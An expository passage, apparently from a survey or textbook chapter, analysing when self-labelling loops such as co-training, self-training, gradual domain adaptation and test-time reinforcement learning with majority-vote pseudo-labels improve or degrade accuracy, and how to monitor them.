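To study learners that can be confident but wrong, Balcan and colleagues follow two quantities. Coverage, C, is the share of positives on which at least one learner is confident. Wrongful coverage, O, is the share of negatives on which at least one learner is confident, and therefore wrong. A fraction ν of links cross between the classes, meaning that an example's two views point to different classes. If C′ and O′ are the values after the next round, then

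C′ = C + κC(1 − C) + ν(O′ − O),
O′ = O + κO(1 − O) + ν(C′ − C),

with both capped at 1. The middle terms are small when few examples are covered, because there is little to spread from, and small again when few remain to be reached. The last terms are the leaks between classes.

Each equation contains the other's result. Substituting one into the other removes the circularity, as long as neither value has reached its cap:

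C′ − C = κ[C(1 − C) + νO(1 − O)] / (1 − ν²),
O′ − O = κ[O(1 − O) + νC(1 − C)] / (1 − ν²).

If half of the examples are positive, accuracy is A = (C + 1 − O)/2, because the loop labels everything else negative. Balcan and colleagues state where accuracy peaks but omit the calculation. It takes one subtraction, using the fact that C(1 − C) − O(1 − O) = (C − O)(1 − C − O):

A′ − A = κ(C − O)(1 − C − O) / (2(1 + ν)).

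Coverage starts above wrongful coverage and stays above it for κ up to 1, so only the factor 1 − C − O can change sign. Accuracy therefore rises until C + O = 1 and then falls.

The table follows the recursion with κ = 1, ν = 0.01 and a start of 5% coverage with no wrong labels.

| Round | Coverage C | Wrongful coverage O | Share of positive labels that are wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
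| 0 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 56.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 96.3% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 95.4% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 10.8% | 9.8% | 94.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 20.5% | 17.0% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 60.1% | 37.5% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 100% | 97.5% | 49.4% | 51.3% |

In the early rounds, the share of wrong labels rises by only about νκ/(1 + κ) per round, here half a percentage point. This slow rise hides the exponential growth of wrongful coverage, because coverage is also growing exponentially. Once coverage includes all the positives, wrongful coverage keeps growing until the loop labels everything positive.

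Changing ν alters the height of the peak much more than its timing:

| Crossing links ν | Best round | Accuracy in that round | Accuracy in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 6 | 95.4% | 70.0% |
| 0.001 | 7 | 99.4% | 95.6% |

Even with one crossing link in a thousand, accuracy falls to 62% by round 14. Cleaner links improve the result and slightly delay the collapse, but the recursion always collapses unless ν is exactly zero and the loop starts with no wrong labels.

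On a balanced task, the loop labels a share (C + O)/2 of all examples positive. This share equals one half exactly at the turning point, C + O = 1, so accuracy peaks when the loop has labelled as many examples positive as there really are. Someone who knows the class shares can watch for this point without more clean labels.

If positives make up a share π of the data, and equal numbers of examples leak in each direction, the same subtraction shows that accuracy rises while

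πC(1 − C) > (1 − π)O(1 − O).

When 22% of examples are positive, as in the course data, and coverage is 90%, accuracy starts to fall once wrongful coverage passes 2.6%, compared with 10% on a balanced task. At 2.6%, the loop labels 21.8% of examples positive, close to the true 22%, so counting positive labels is still a good guide to when accuracy starts to fall.

All of this depends on the recursion, which Balcan and colleagues present as a heuristic. It assumes that both classes spread at the same rate and that crossing links are evenly distributed. If the negatives are more scattered than the positives, wrong labels spread more slowly and accuracy peaks later than estimated from the count.

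### Simulated clusters

Balcan and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view. They linked each cluster in the first view to three in the second. Each link went to a random cluster of the opposite class with probability ν, the crossing rate, and otherwise to a random cluster of the same class. They let confidence spread from a set of positive clusters in the first view, with ν set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

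As predicted, coverage of the positives grew exponentially, and accuracy on the negatives fell exponentially after a delay. Overall accuracy began to drop at roughly the point where the two curves crossed (C = 1 − O). The plots span about 8, 10 and 14 rounds, far fewer than the hundreds the theorem's proof allows for.

The simulation supports deriving the recursion from random links, but it makes the same main assumptions as the recursion: both classes have the same structure, the crossing links are random, and a single link is enough for a label to take over a cluster. Real crossing links may be concentrated in a few regions, as they were around "internet cookies" in NELL. Wrong labels could then fill those regions early and spread slowly beyond them.

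### Which examples the labels can reach

Loops such as Blum and Mitchell's pass on labels of both classes, so correct labels can outvote wrong ones. Wang and Zhou analysed this case in *A New Analysis of Co-Training* (2010) and included the analysis in their 2017 theory. In their graphs, each point is an example rather than a cluster. Each view has its own graph, which links two examples if their features in that view suggest the same label.

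Within a view, labels spread by averaging. Labelled examples have fixed scores of +1 or −1, and each unlabelled example repeatedly takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores until the scores settle. The sign of the final score gives the label, and an example that no label reaches keeps a score of zero. The labels from each view then serve as given labels in the other, where they spread further.

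Suppose first that every link is clean, meaning that it joins two examples of the same class. Wang and Zhou prove that co-training then labels every unlabelled example correctly if and only if each one is connected to a correctly labelled example by a path of links, which can come from either view. For example, suppose page A is correctly labelled, page B has similar text to A, C has the same hyperlink text as B, and D has similar text to C. If there are no other links, the label can spread from A to D only when both views are used.

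The condition is sufficient because, as long as part of such a path is unlabelled, one of the views links a labelled example to an unlabelled one. It is necessary because a label can reach an example only along such a path.

Connection is a weaker requirement than expansion because the path between examples can be arbitrarily narrow. A chain of 1,000 examples is connected, but if the learners are confident on exactly half of it, only one example can carry the labels onward, so κ is at most about 0.002. Connection determines whether labels eventually reach every example, and κ limits how long that takes.

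When links are impure, Wang and Zhou add a second condition. For each example that labels reach, labels that match its class must have more influence than wrong ones. This influence can be pictured as a random walk that starts at the unlabelled example and stops at the first labelled one. The example gets the right label if the walk is more likely to stop at a label of its own class than at a wrong one. For example, a page with equally strong links to two correct labels and one wrong label, and no other links, gets the right label because the influences are 2/3 and 1/3.

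This second condition nearly restates the conclusion, because an example gets the right label exactly when the correct influence is larger. As written, it also covers only examples that a view reaches through the other view's labels. The first round, in which labels spread from the clean examples, needs the same check. If the only clean label in a group of mostly positive pages is on a negative page, the whole group starts out labeled negative, which is wrong for most of its pages.

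Wang and Zhou also give a version that tolerates some error. Let ε be the largest fraction of examples outside the majority class in any connected group, in either view. If labels eventually reach every example, and the correct labels entering each new group outnumber the wrong ones by a sufficient margin, accuracy is at least 1 − ε. This version has the same gap in the first round.

Accuracy also depends on the path that labels take. For labels spread by averaging over a single graph, *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2022) bounds the average error of examples k links away from the nearest clean label by a sum of k terms, so the guarantee weakens with distance. Each term grows with the weight of links between classes. Mistakes further out have little effect on the bound when most links lead back towards the clean labels, but their effect can grow exponentially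 when most lead away. Adding links shortens the distances but helps only if few of the new links connect different classes.

### What a practitioner can check before training

A practitioner can easily check connection by building both graphs, combining their links, and counting the unlabelled examples in groups that contain no clean label. Labels cannot reach those examples through these links, whatever the learner or number of rounds, so each such group needs a clean label of its own.

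Wang and Zhou tested this on the course pages and on an artificial data set of 800 examples, linking each example to its nearest neighbour in each view. With clean labels on 10% to 50% of the data, the combined graph left far fewer examples cut off than either view's graph, and co-training made far fewer errors than either view alone. But on the artificial data, error rates stayed at about 30% or more even with half the examples labelled. At most a fifth of the unlabelled examples were cut off in any graph, so impure links must account for many of the errors.

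They also used the count to choose a feature split, by dividing the words of the course pages at random in ten ways and keeping the split that connected the most unlabelled pages to clean labels. Co-training with this split always beat using all the words in one view, and did about as well as a random split or better. The full text gave a graph with 27 separate groups, a random split gave 13, and the chosen split gave 9. The test takes little computation, but it counts wrong links as well as right ones, so a useless graph that joins every page to every other would get a perfect score.

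Unlabelled data can't show whether links cross between classes. If people check 300 random links and find none that cross, the crossing rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checked links with no crossings. In the recursion above, accuracy in round 10 is 70% with a crossing rate of 1% and 96% with a rate of 0.1%.

The coefficient κ is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the worst pair of confident regions. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that checking the expansion of every subset exactly is coNP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They prove that a finite sample can still give a reliable estimate if expansion is required only of the regions that a particular kind of student could produce. Finding the worst of those regions remains intractable, so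 they train a student on several samples and take the smallest expansion they find.

One study tried this on film reviews that a crude rule had labelled by counting the words "incredible" and "horrible". Its version of expansion covers a single round of teaching and measures how well correctly labelled reviews connect, through paraphrases, to wrongly labelled ones.

| Reviews | Estimated expansion | Rule's error | Bound on the student's error | Student's worst error in five runs |
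|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The estimates correctly indicated that the student would improve on the rule for negative reviews, and left open whether it would for positive ones. But Lang and colleagues needed the true labels to separate the rule's correct labels from its mistakes. Their search can also miss the region that expands least, which makes the estimate of κ too high and the bound too optimistic.

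## Training one learner on its own labels

In co-training, one learner can correct another because they make different mistakes. Self-training uses only one learner, so any improvement must come from another source.

### Why a learner can stay as it is

A classifier already fits every hard label it has assigned. If it also fits the clean labels, it is a fixed point of self-training, meaning that retraining on both sets can return it unchanged in every round. Retraining might instead return another rule that fits equally well, but the labels give no reason to expect that rule to be more accurate.

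A model is even more likely to stay unchanged when it trains on its own soft labels than on hard ones, because it already has the lowest possible loss on its own probabilities, as Kumar and colleagues show. With hard labels, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one experiment, a network learned upright handwritten digits from clean labels, then trained on its own labels for digits rotated step by step to 60 degrees. It reached 84% accuracy with hard labels and regularisation, 44% with soft labels, and 46% with hard labels but no regularisation.

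Self-training helps only if something makes a more accurate rule a better solution than the teacher's rule. One way is to limit the student's capacity so that it can't reproduce the teacher exactly. Another is to penalise the student when small changes to an input change its label. A vote over several predictions can also help, because the winning label may be more accurate than a typical single prediction.

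Training a classifier on its own labels isn't guaranteed to improve it. Kumar and colleagues show that a regularised classifier can double its loss in a single round, even when the data distribution stays the same. They also prove that, with an unchanging distribution and unlimited examples, a starting loss of α can grow to at most (T + 1)α after T rounds. A loss of 2% could therefore reach at most 22% after ten rounds.

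### Consistency between neighbouring examples

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a consistency penalty can make a student more accurate than its pseudo-labels. They define a set of allowed changes to an input, such as cropping an image or altering each pixel slightly, and call two examples neighbours if allowed changes could turn both into the same input.

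The theorem makes two assumptions about the data. The separation assumption is that allowed changes rarely alter the true class: at most a fraction μ of examples have an allowed change that does. The expansion assumption is that, within each class, any small set of examples V has a much larger neighbourhood:

P(neighbourhood of V) ≥ min[κ × P(V), 1].

Here κ is a multiplier, unlike the coefficient for two views. Every set is contained in its own neighbourhood, so κ = 1 always holds. The theorem requires κ above 3 for every set no larger than the set of the teacher's mistakes in its worst class. The teacher must also be wrong on less than a third of each class. If its error rate in the worst class is a, the κ in the bound can't exceed 1/a.

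The student minimises a weighted sum of two quantities: its disagreement d with the teacher, and the share I of examples whose label some allowed change would alter. The sum is

(κ + 1)/(κ − 1) × d + 2κ/(κ − 1) × I.

The theorem then states that

student's error ≤ 2/(κ − 1) × teacher's error + 2κ/(κ − 1) × μ.

With κ = 5 and perfect separation, the student's error is at most half the teacher's. The cap on κ makes the guarantee much stronger for accurate teachers. The table shows the best case, in which μ is zero, the teacher is equally accurate on every class, and the data expand enough to reach the cap.

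| Teacher's error | Largest usable κ | Bound on the student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 25.7% |
| 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% |

The proof shows that a consistent student that kept the teacher's mistakes would have to make too many new ones. A simple case has 1,000 examples, a teacher that is wrong on 100 of them, κ = 5, μ = 0, and a student that always gives neighbours the same label.

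1. Suppose the student repeats 30 of the teacher's mistakes. By expansion, those 30 examples have a neighbourhood of at least 150 examples from the same classes.
2. At most 100 of the 150 are mistakes of the teacher, so the teacher labelled at least 50 of them correctly. The student gives them the same wrong labels as their neighbours, and so contradicts the teacher on all 50.
3. The student also contradicts the teacher on the 70 mistakes that it corrected, for a total of at least 120.
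4. The true rule is just as consistent and contradicts the teacher only 100 times, so training prefers it to this student.

The two totals are equal when the student repeats 25 mistakes, so it can repeat at most 25. By the same count, it can make at most 25 new ones. The student therefore makes at most 50 mistakes, half as many as the teacher.

Wei and colleagues give examples of data that meet the expansion condition. If each class is a spherical normal distribution in many dimensions, the small changes to inputs can be chosen so that κ = 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class. A teacher that mislabels no more than 16% of any class can then train a student whose error is at most 40% of the teacher's error, plus 2.4μ.

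They also prove a result that uses no pseudo-labels. Suppose κ exceeds 1 for sets of up to half of each class, and μ is small compared with the smallest class. Then the most consistent classifier that uses every label often enough has an error of at most the larger of 2μ and κμ/(κ − 1), once its labels are matched to the right classes, which is the only step that needs pseudo-labels.

### When the teacher mislabels a whole cluster

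The theorem does not apply if the teacher mislabels an entire cluster that has no neighbours outside it, because the cluster's neighbourhood is then the cluster itself and κ is 1. A student that copies the mistake gives neighbouring points the same label and matches every pseudo-label in the cluster, so neither part of its training objective penalises the mistake.

Consistency can even increase the error in such a cluster. If the cluster's examples are all linked through neighbours, a fully consistent student must give them all the same label, and it disagrees with the teacher least by choosing the teacher's most common label. On a two-class task, the student therefore gets the whole cluster right if the teacher is right on 60% of it, but gets the whole cluster wrong if the teacher is right on only 40%.

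Larger allowed changes give each example more neighbours, which raises κ, but they are also more likely to alter the true class, as when turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. At κ = 5, each percentage point of μ adds 2.5 points to the bound. If each student became the next teacher and κ stayed at 5, the bound would settle at 5μ rather than fall to zero.

A practitioner can't check κ on the training set, because expansion is a property of the whole distribution. Real training images are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues illustrated the assumption with images from a generative model, where they could search for correctly classified neighbours of misclassified images. The theorem also requires the student to find the best solution to its training problem and to keep its prediction unchanged under the worst allowed change to an input.

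### Students that surpass a crude teacher

Lang and colleagues relax the last of these requirements. Their bounds also cover students that give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours. In the simplest form, for a student that is fully consistent, the error within one class satisfies

student's error ≤ d + e(1 − 3κ/2),

where e is the teacher's error in that class and d is how often the student contradicts the teacher. In this version, κ measures how well correctly labelled examples connect to wrongly labelled ones, and it can't exceed 1. The triangle inequality would give only d + e.

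Their film-review experiment shows that the choice of student matters. The teacher used only two words, "incredible" and "horrible", so a student that counts words could put all its weight on them and reproduce the teacher exactly. Lang and colleagues instead used a linear classifier on features from a pretrained language model, which can't easily isolate two words. Its labels differed from the teacher's on up to 12% of negative reviews and 29% of positive ones. For negative reviews, where the teacher's error was 11%, the triangle inequality bounds the student's error at 23%. The formula above lowers that bound to 9%, and a tighter version gives the 5% reported earlier.

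The student also learned to label reviews that its teacher had skipped. The teacher abstained whenever the two words appeared equally often, including when neither appeared. On those reviews, the student's worst error in five runs was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The bounds on these errors were 37% and 33%, respectively. Self-training with a confidence threshold also leaves examples unlabelled, so it too depends on generalising from the labelled examples to the skipped ones.

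### Data that change gradually

Many systems have to label data that drift over time, as sensors age or fashions change. A classifier can adapt by training on its own labels for each period in turn. Kumar and colleagues compared this with three simpler approaches. The accuracies below are for the final period.

| Method | Artificial data | Rotated digits | School portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
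| Self-train on the final period only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-train on all periods mixed together | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-train on each period in order | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The order helps because each step is small enough for the old classifier to label most of the new data correctly. The examples themselves must change gradually. In another test, the proportion of rotated digits increased gradually, but the digits jumped straight from upright to a rotation of about 55 to 60 degrees. Accuracy was 33.5%, no better than when training jumped directly to the final period.

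Kumar and colleagues bound how much the loss can grow at each step. Suppose no example moves further than ρ in one step, and let R be the limit on the size of a linear classifier's weights. The classifier then aims to keep the data at least 1/R from its boundary, and ρ must be smaller than that. With unlimited data and a perfect classifier available at every step, each step multiplies the bound on the loss by

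2 / (1 − ρR).

The denominator accounts for how far the data move. If the old classifier mislabels an example after it moves, the example was already close to the boundary or on the wrong side, so its loss was at least 1 − ρR. The 2 appears because the proof counts each wrong pseudo-label twice, once as a disagreement with the true rule and once as an error the student copies. The bound therefore doubles at every step even if the data hardly move.

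*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) gives a bound that adds to the starting error instead of multiplying it. The added terms grow in proportion to the number of steps T and the average shift between periods. The bound also applies to more kinds of loss and classifier. With unlimited data and the loss that Kumar and colleagues use, it rises by at least ρR per step if every example moves by ρ.

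The table compares the two bounds over ten steps, starting from a loss of 0.1%. It uses the smallest increase the additive bound allows. A dash means the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

| Step | Multiplying, ρR = 0.01 | Adding, ρR = 0.01 | Multiplying, ρR = 0.2 | Adding, ρR = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.25% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 40.1% |
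| 5 | 3.4% | 5.1% | 9.8% | – |
| 10 | – | 10.1% | – | – |

The additive bound is much better for many small steps, while the multiplicative bound is better for a few larger steps from an accurate start. Loss can compound, as in Kumar and colleagues' worst case, where it grows from 1% to at least 16% in ten steps. This doesn't contradict the additive bound, which soon guarantees nothing for shifts as large as the ones in that case.

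More fundamentally, the additive bound doesn't show that gradual self-training is better than never updating, although the experiments above show that it can be. The bound's proof assumes that each student agrees with its teacher on every training example, which is the fixed point described earlier. A lemma in the same paper limits how much any fixed classifier's error can change when the data shift, and applying it to the first classifier gives a bound that also grows in proportion to the total shift.

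Wang and colleagues also varied the number of steps, T, between a fixed start and end. On four data sets, the final error fell and then rose as they added steps. They see this as support for their theory, but the formula explains it only partly. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the terms that depend on T are T/√n and 1/√(nT), where n is the number of examples per step. Their sum is smallest when T is below 1, so according to the formula, T should be as small as possible. In practice, people have to find the right number of steps by experiment, which requires some clean labels from the final period.

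Under stronger assumptions, errors need not accumulate. Kumar and colleagues prove this for two classes that follow round normal distributions of equal spread. The final classifier is optimal if the first classifier is nearly optimal, the shifts are small, and unlabelled data are unlimited.

### Rewarding a model for matching its own majority

Language models give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so one model can supply several predictions to average. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, describe this as spending extra computation to get better training signals. The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced for questions with short, checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. For each question:

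1. The model writes 64 solutions, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely.

The loop then moves to the next question and goes through the whole set 10 to 80 times. The updated model votes again on each pass, so the pseudo-labels can change. The training questions are the test questions without their answers.

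The gains were often large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Its MATH-500 score was close to the result of training on the true answers. Some scores fell slightly. The same model dropped from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and another model dropped from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

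Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 26% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, lower than its 36% on problems of medium difficulty. After training on the easiest problems, its solutions were about a quarter of their previous length, and its accuracy was 71%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to the instruction-tuned version of the same model in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Comparing the two versions suggests the same conclusion, although the sampling settings differed somewhat between the studies.

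| Test | Original model, before and after | Instruction-tuned version, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7%, 15.8% | 11.1%, 19.1% |
| AMC | 28.6%, 48.9% | 46.8%, 53.7% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7%, 73.0% | 73.2%, 77.9% |
| GPQA | 24.9%, 26.1% | 25.8%, 28.4% |

On MATH-500, the gain shrinks from 40 points to 5. On AIME, it is about 8 points for both versions, so better formatting can't explain all of the gains.

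The two studies also differ on whether training can improve a model much beyond its initial majority vote. In Zuo and colleagues' run on AMC, another mathematics competition, the original model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority vote. Wang and colleagues, using the instruction-tuned version, found that training mainly made the model more reliable on problems its initial majority vote had already got right, and only occasionally led it to solve others.

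### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, with the rest scattered over other answers. In a vote over 64 samples, the wrong answer leads the right one by 12.8 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. It wins about 96.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The wrong answer wins more often as the number of samples grows, from about 82% of the time with 16 samples to more than 99.9% with 256.

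Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error. Error from random variation between samples shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but more samples don't reduce the error from questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong. The votes don't show which questions these are.

Training then rewards the winning answer, which makes it more likely. Suppose, for example, that each update multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5 and shrinks the probabilities of all the other answers in proportion.

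| Updates | Probability of the wrong answer | Probability of the right answer | Chance that the next vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 24% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% | practically zero |
| 10 | 98% | 1% | practically zero |

If the right answer had started with 50% and the wrong one with 30%, the same process would have raised the right answer to 98%. On a test with half the questions of each kind, average accuracy would rise from 40% to about 50%. The loop would look successful even though the right answer had almost disappeared from the model's output on half the questions.

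Zuo and colleagues explain why TTRL can work even when most pseudo-labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the 7-billion-parameter model's majority answers, which are used as pseudo-labels, were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly received no reward. On average, the untrained model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers.

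However, when the pseudo-label is wrong, every solution that earns a reward is wrong, even if many others correctly earn nothing. The update therefore still moves the model towards a wrong answer on that question. The improvement has to come from questions with correct pseudo-labels and from behaviour that carries over between questions. In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, where the wrong answers are concentrated, only 20% of the rewards would be correct.

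Results at different difficulty levels fit this account. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of the five levels of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain to the model's limited knowledge of the harder problems.

### Other ways to choose the reward

One approach, Co-Reward, takes the label for a question from the model's answers to another version of it, such as a rephrasing, and trains the model to answer both the same way. This resembles co-training with two views, but the two versions carry the same information and the same model answers both. If the model misunderstands a concept, it will probably make the same mistake on both.

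Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison covers five models and six tests. Besides TTRL and Co-Reward, it includes RENT, which rewards the model for being confident, and their own method, PC-Dr.DPO. The table counts how runs ended across the 30 combinations of model and test. A run counts as collapsed if it broke down before the end of training.

| Method | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Collapsed |
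|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| TTRL | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Co-Reward | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | 27 | 1 | 2 |

Co-Reward did better than TTRL in two of the 30 combinations and worse in 23. Both of the better results were on the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. For one model on those questions, TTRL collapsed, while Co-Reward finished at 35.8%, below the model's starting score of 43.5%.

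Some failures were severe even though they don't count as collapses. TTRL lowered one small model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 10.9%, and Co-Reward lowered it to 10.8%. The questions have up to ten options, so both results are close to guessing. The model may have drifted towards giving the same letter every time, which would earn the full reward on every question.

PC-Dr.DPO trains the model more cautiously when the majority is smaller. It uses pairs of solutions, one that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't. When the vote is close, it gives most weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the same order as the vote, so the update tends to be small. It also stores a question's solutions the first time they all agree, and returns to them if a later vote picks a different answer. Without this store, one model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 56.3% instead of 58.4%. On the MMLU-Pro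 questions where accuracy fell to 10.9% with TTRL, it rose to 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO.

These changes reduce the damage from unstable votes, but Wang and colleagues don't expect them to correct a wrong answer that the model clearly favours. Such an answer looks reliable, and the store could keep it even after the model has begun to favour a different one.

Other methods are stricter about which majority answers they accept. The method in *What If Consensus Lies* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to steer the model away from other answers. A strict threshold would slow the damage in the example above but not prevent it. If an answer needed at least 39 of the 64 votes, the wrong one would be accepted only about 5% of the time. Over 80 passes through the questions, it would still be accepted about four times and the right answer almost never, so nearly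 every pseudo-label accepted for this question would be wrong.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards useful information about the less common answers. Keeping that information would show that an answer with 30% of the votes has substantial support, but not whether it is correct.

A check from outside the model can supply that evidence. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of questions where the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty. Their method has a language model turn each solution into a short program and run it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts for more than one vote. The method improved on TTRL most on the hardest test.

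| Model and test | Before training | TTRL | With tool verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AIME 2024 | 6.0% | 13.3% | 17.1% |

The gain on MATH-500 is smaller than the variation between evaluation runs, which had a standard deviation of more than 3 points. The gains on AIME are larger than the variation for the two Qwen models and about equal to it for Llama.

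How much verification helps depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example, suppose 80% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones pass the check. The right answer then wins on average if each verified solution counts for slightly more than two votes. If the wrong solutions pass at more than three fifths of the rate of the right ones, no weight makes the right answer win on average, because the wrong answer also leads among the verified solutions.

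The program follows the solution's reasoning, so it should catch arithmetic errors more reliably than misreadings of the problem. If the solution sets up the wrong equation, the program can solve that same equation and confirm the wrong answer. Liao and colleagues extended the method to logic puzzles, using a solver that checks logical statements. Many tasks have no such check, and a second language model is a weaker substitute because accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

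## Monitoring the loop, stopping it and correcting it

A loop can improve for many rounds and then get worse, even as its learners grow more confident and agree more often. Whoever runs the loop therefore has to measure it every round, and some of those measurements need clean labels.

### What to measure each round

The most direct way to monitor the loop is to measure accuracy on held-out clean labels. These examples must stay out of both training sets, and they should be a random sample of the data the finished classifier will be used on. With 200 examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a one-point fall between rounds may be noise. The main limitation is that this check can miss errors in small regions of the data. If a region makes up 1% of the data, only about 2 of the 200 examples fall in it, and getting the whole region wrong lowers accuracy by just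 one point.

The held-out examples should also include types of example that the loop doesn't train on. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports five runs in which a chart-reading model trained on the majority of its own answers. Accuracy on single charts of the types used in training fell in three runs and rose slightly in two. Accuracy on pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, which the training left out, fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 points, although the model's answers to them became more consistent.

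A second measurement is the accuracy of the newest pseudo-labels, which a person estimates by checking a random sample. It gives an earlier warning than the accuracy of the whole training set. If the first 4,000 pseudo-labels are 97% correct and the next 1,000 are only 82% correct, all 5,000 together are still 94% correct.

A sample of 100 new labels is enough to catch a large rise in the error rate. If 5% of new labels are normally wrong, the sample will contain 10 or more wrong ones only about 3% of the time. If the rate rises to 15%, it will contain that many about 94% of the time. If 10 wrong labels trigger an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 rounds is more than half, so it makes sense to check another 100 labels before stopping the loop. The sample does not cover examples that the loop leaves out. In the sky-image experiment, nearly all the admitted labels were correct,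 yet training on them gave no consistent gain because most came from easy images.

Disagreement between the learners costs nothing to measure, but it misses every mistake that they share.

Class proportions can also be measured without extra labelling, and are most useful when the true proportions are known. In Balcan and colleagues' model of spreading labels, accuracy on a balanced task peaks when the number of examples the loop has labelled positive equals the true number of positives. Proportions don't reveal mistakes that cancel out, such as 50 course pages labelled "other" and 50 other pages labelled "course page". They should be calculated from the classifier's predictions on all the unlabelled data. Blum and Mitchell's loop adds a fixed number of labels per class, so the proportions among its pseudo-labels can't change however bad the classifiers become.

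### Co-training that peaked and then declined

Pierce and Cardie (2001), in *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*, tested co-training on noun-phrase bracketing, which marks where each simple noun phrase in a sentence begins and ends. Co-training closed 36% of the gap to classifiers trained on true labels for all the data, but further rounds lowered accuracy.

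Pierce and Cardie blamed the decline on worsening labels, as Rebbapragada and Wagstaff (2011) recount in *Using Ensemble Decisions and Active Selection to Improve Low-Cost Labeling*. A few random mistakes would rarely cause a decline. If 6% of the labels were wrong at random, a classifier would need only about 1.3 times as many examples as with clean labels, by Angluin and Laird's formula, and a loop adds examples every round. A lasting decline therefore suggests that the noise rate is much higher, that the mistakes follow a pattern the classifiers can learn, or that the confident examples are not typical of the rest.

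Wang and Zhou note that learners can make each other worse when trained on too few clean labels and have little to gain from each other with very many.

Pierce and Cardie's remedy was to have an oracle, a labeller that is always right, label the examples that the classifiers selected. This keeps wrong labels out of the training set, but in practice a person has to check every selected example. If 5% of the classifiers' labels were wrong, a person would read about 20 examples to find each mistake. How much time this saves over ordinary labelling depends on how much faster a person can confirm a label than supply one.

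### Where to spend a person's time

A person can instead label the examples on which the learners are least certain. Muslea and colleagues (2001), in *Selective Sampling + Semi-Supervised Learning = Robust Multi-View Learning*, alternated this labelling with rounds of pseudo-labelling. They tested the method on 60 text-classification problems, varying how strongly the views depended on each other and how often they conflicted. It clearly beat four methods that used only pseudo-labels, while using no more clean labels in total.

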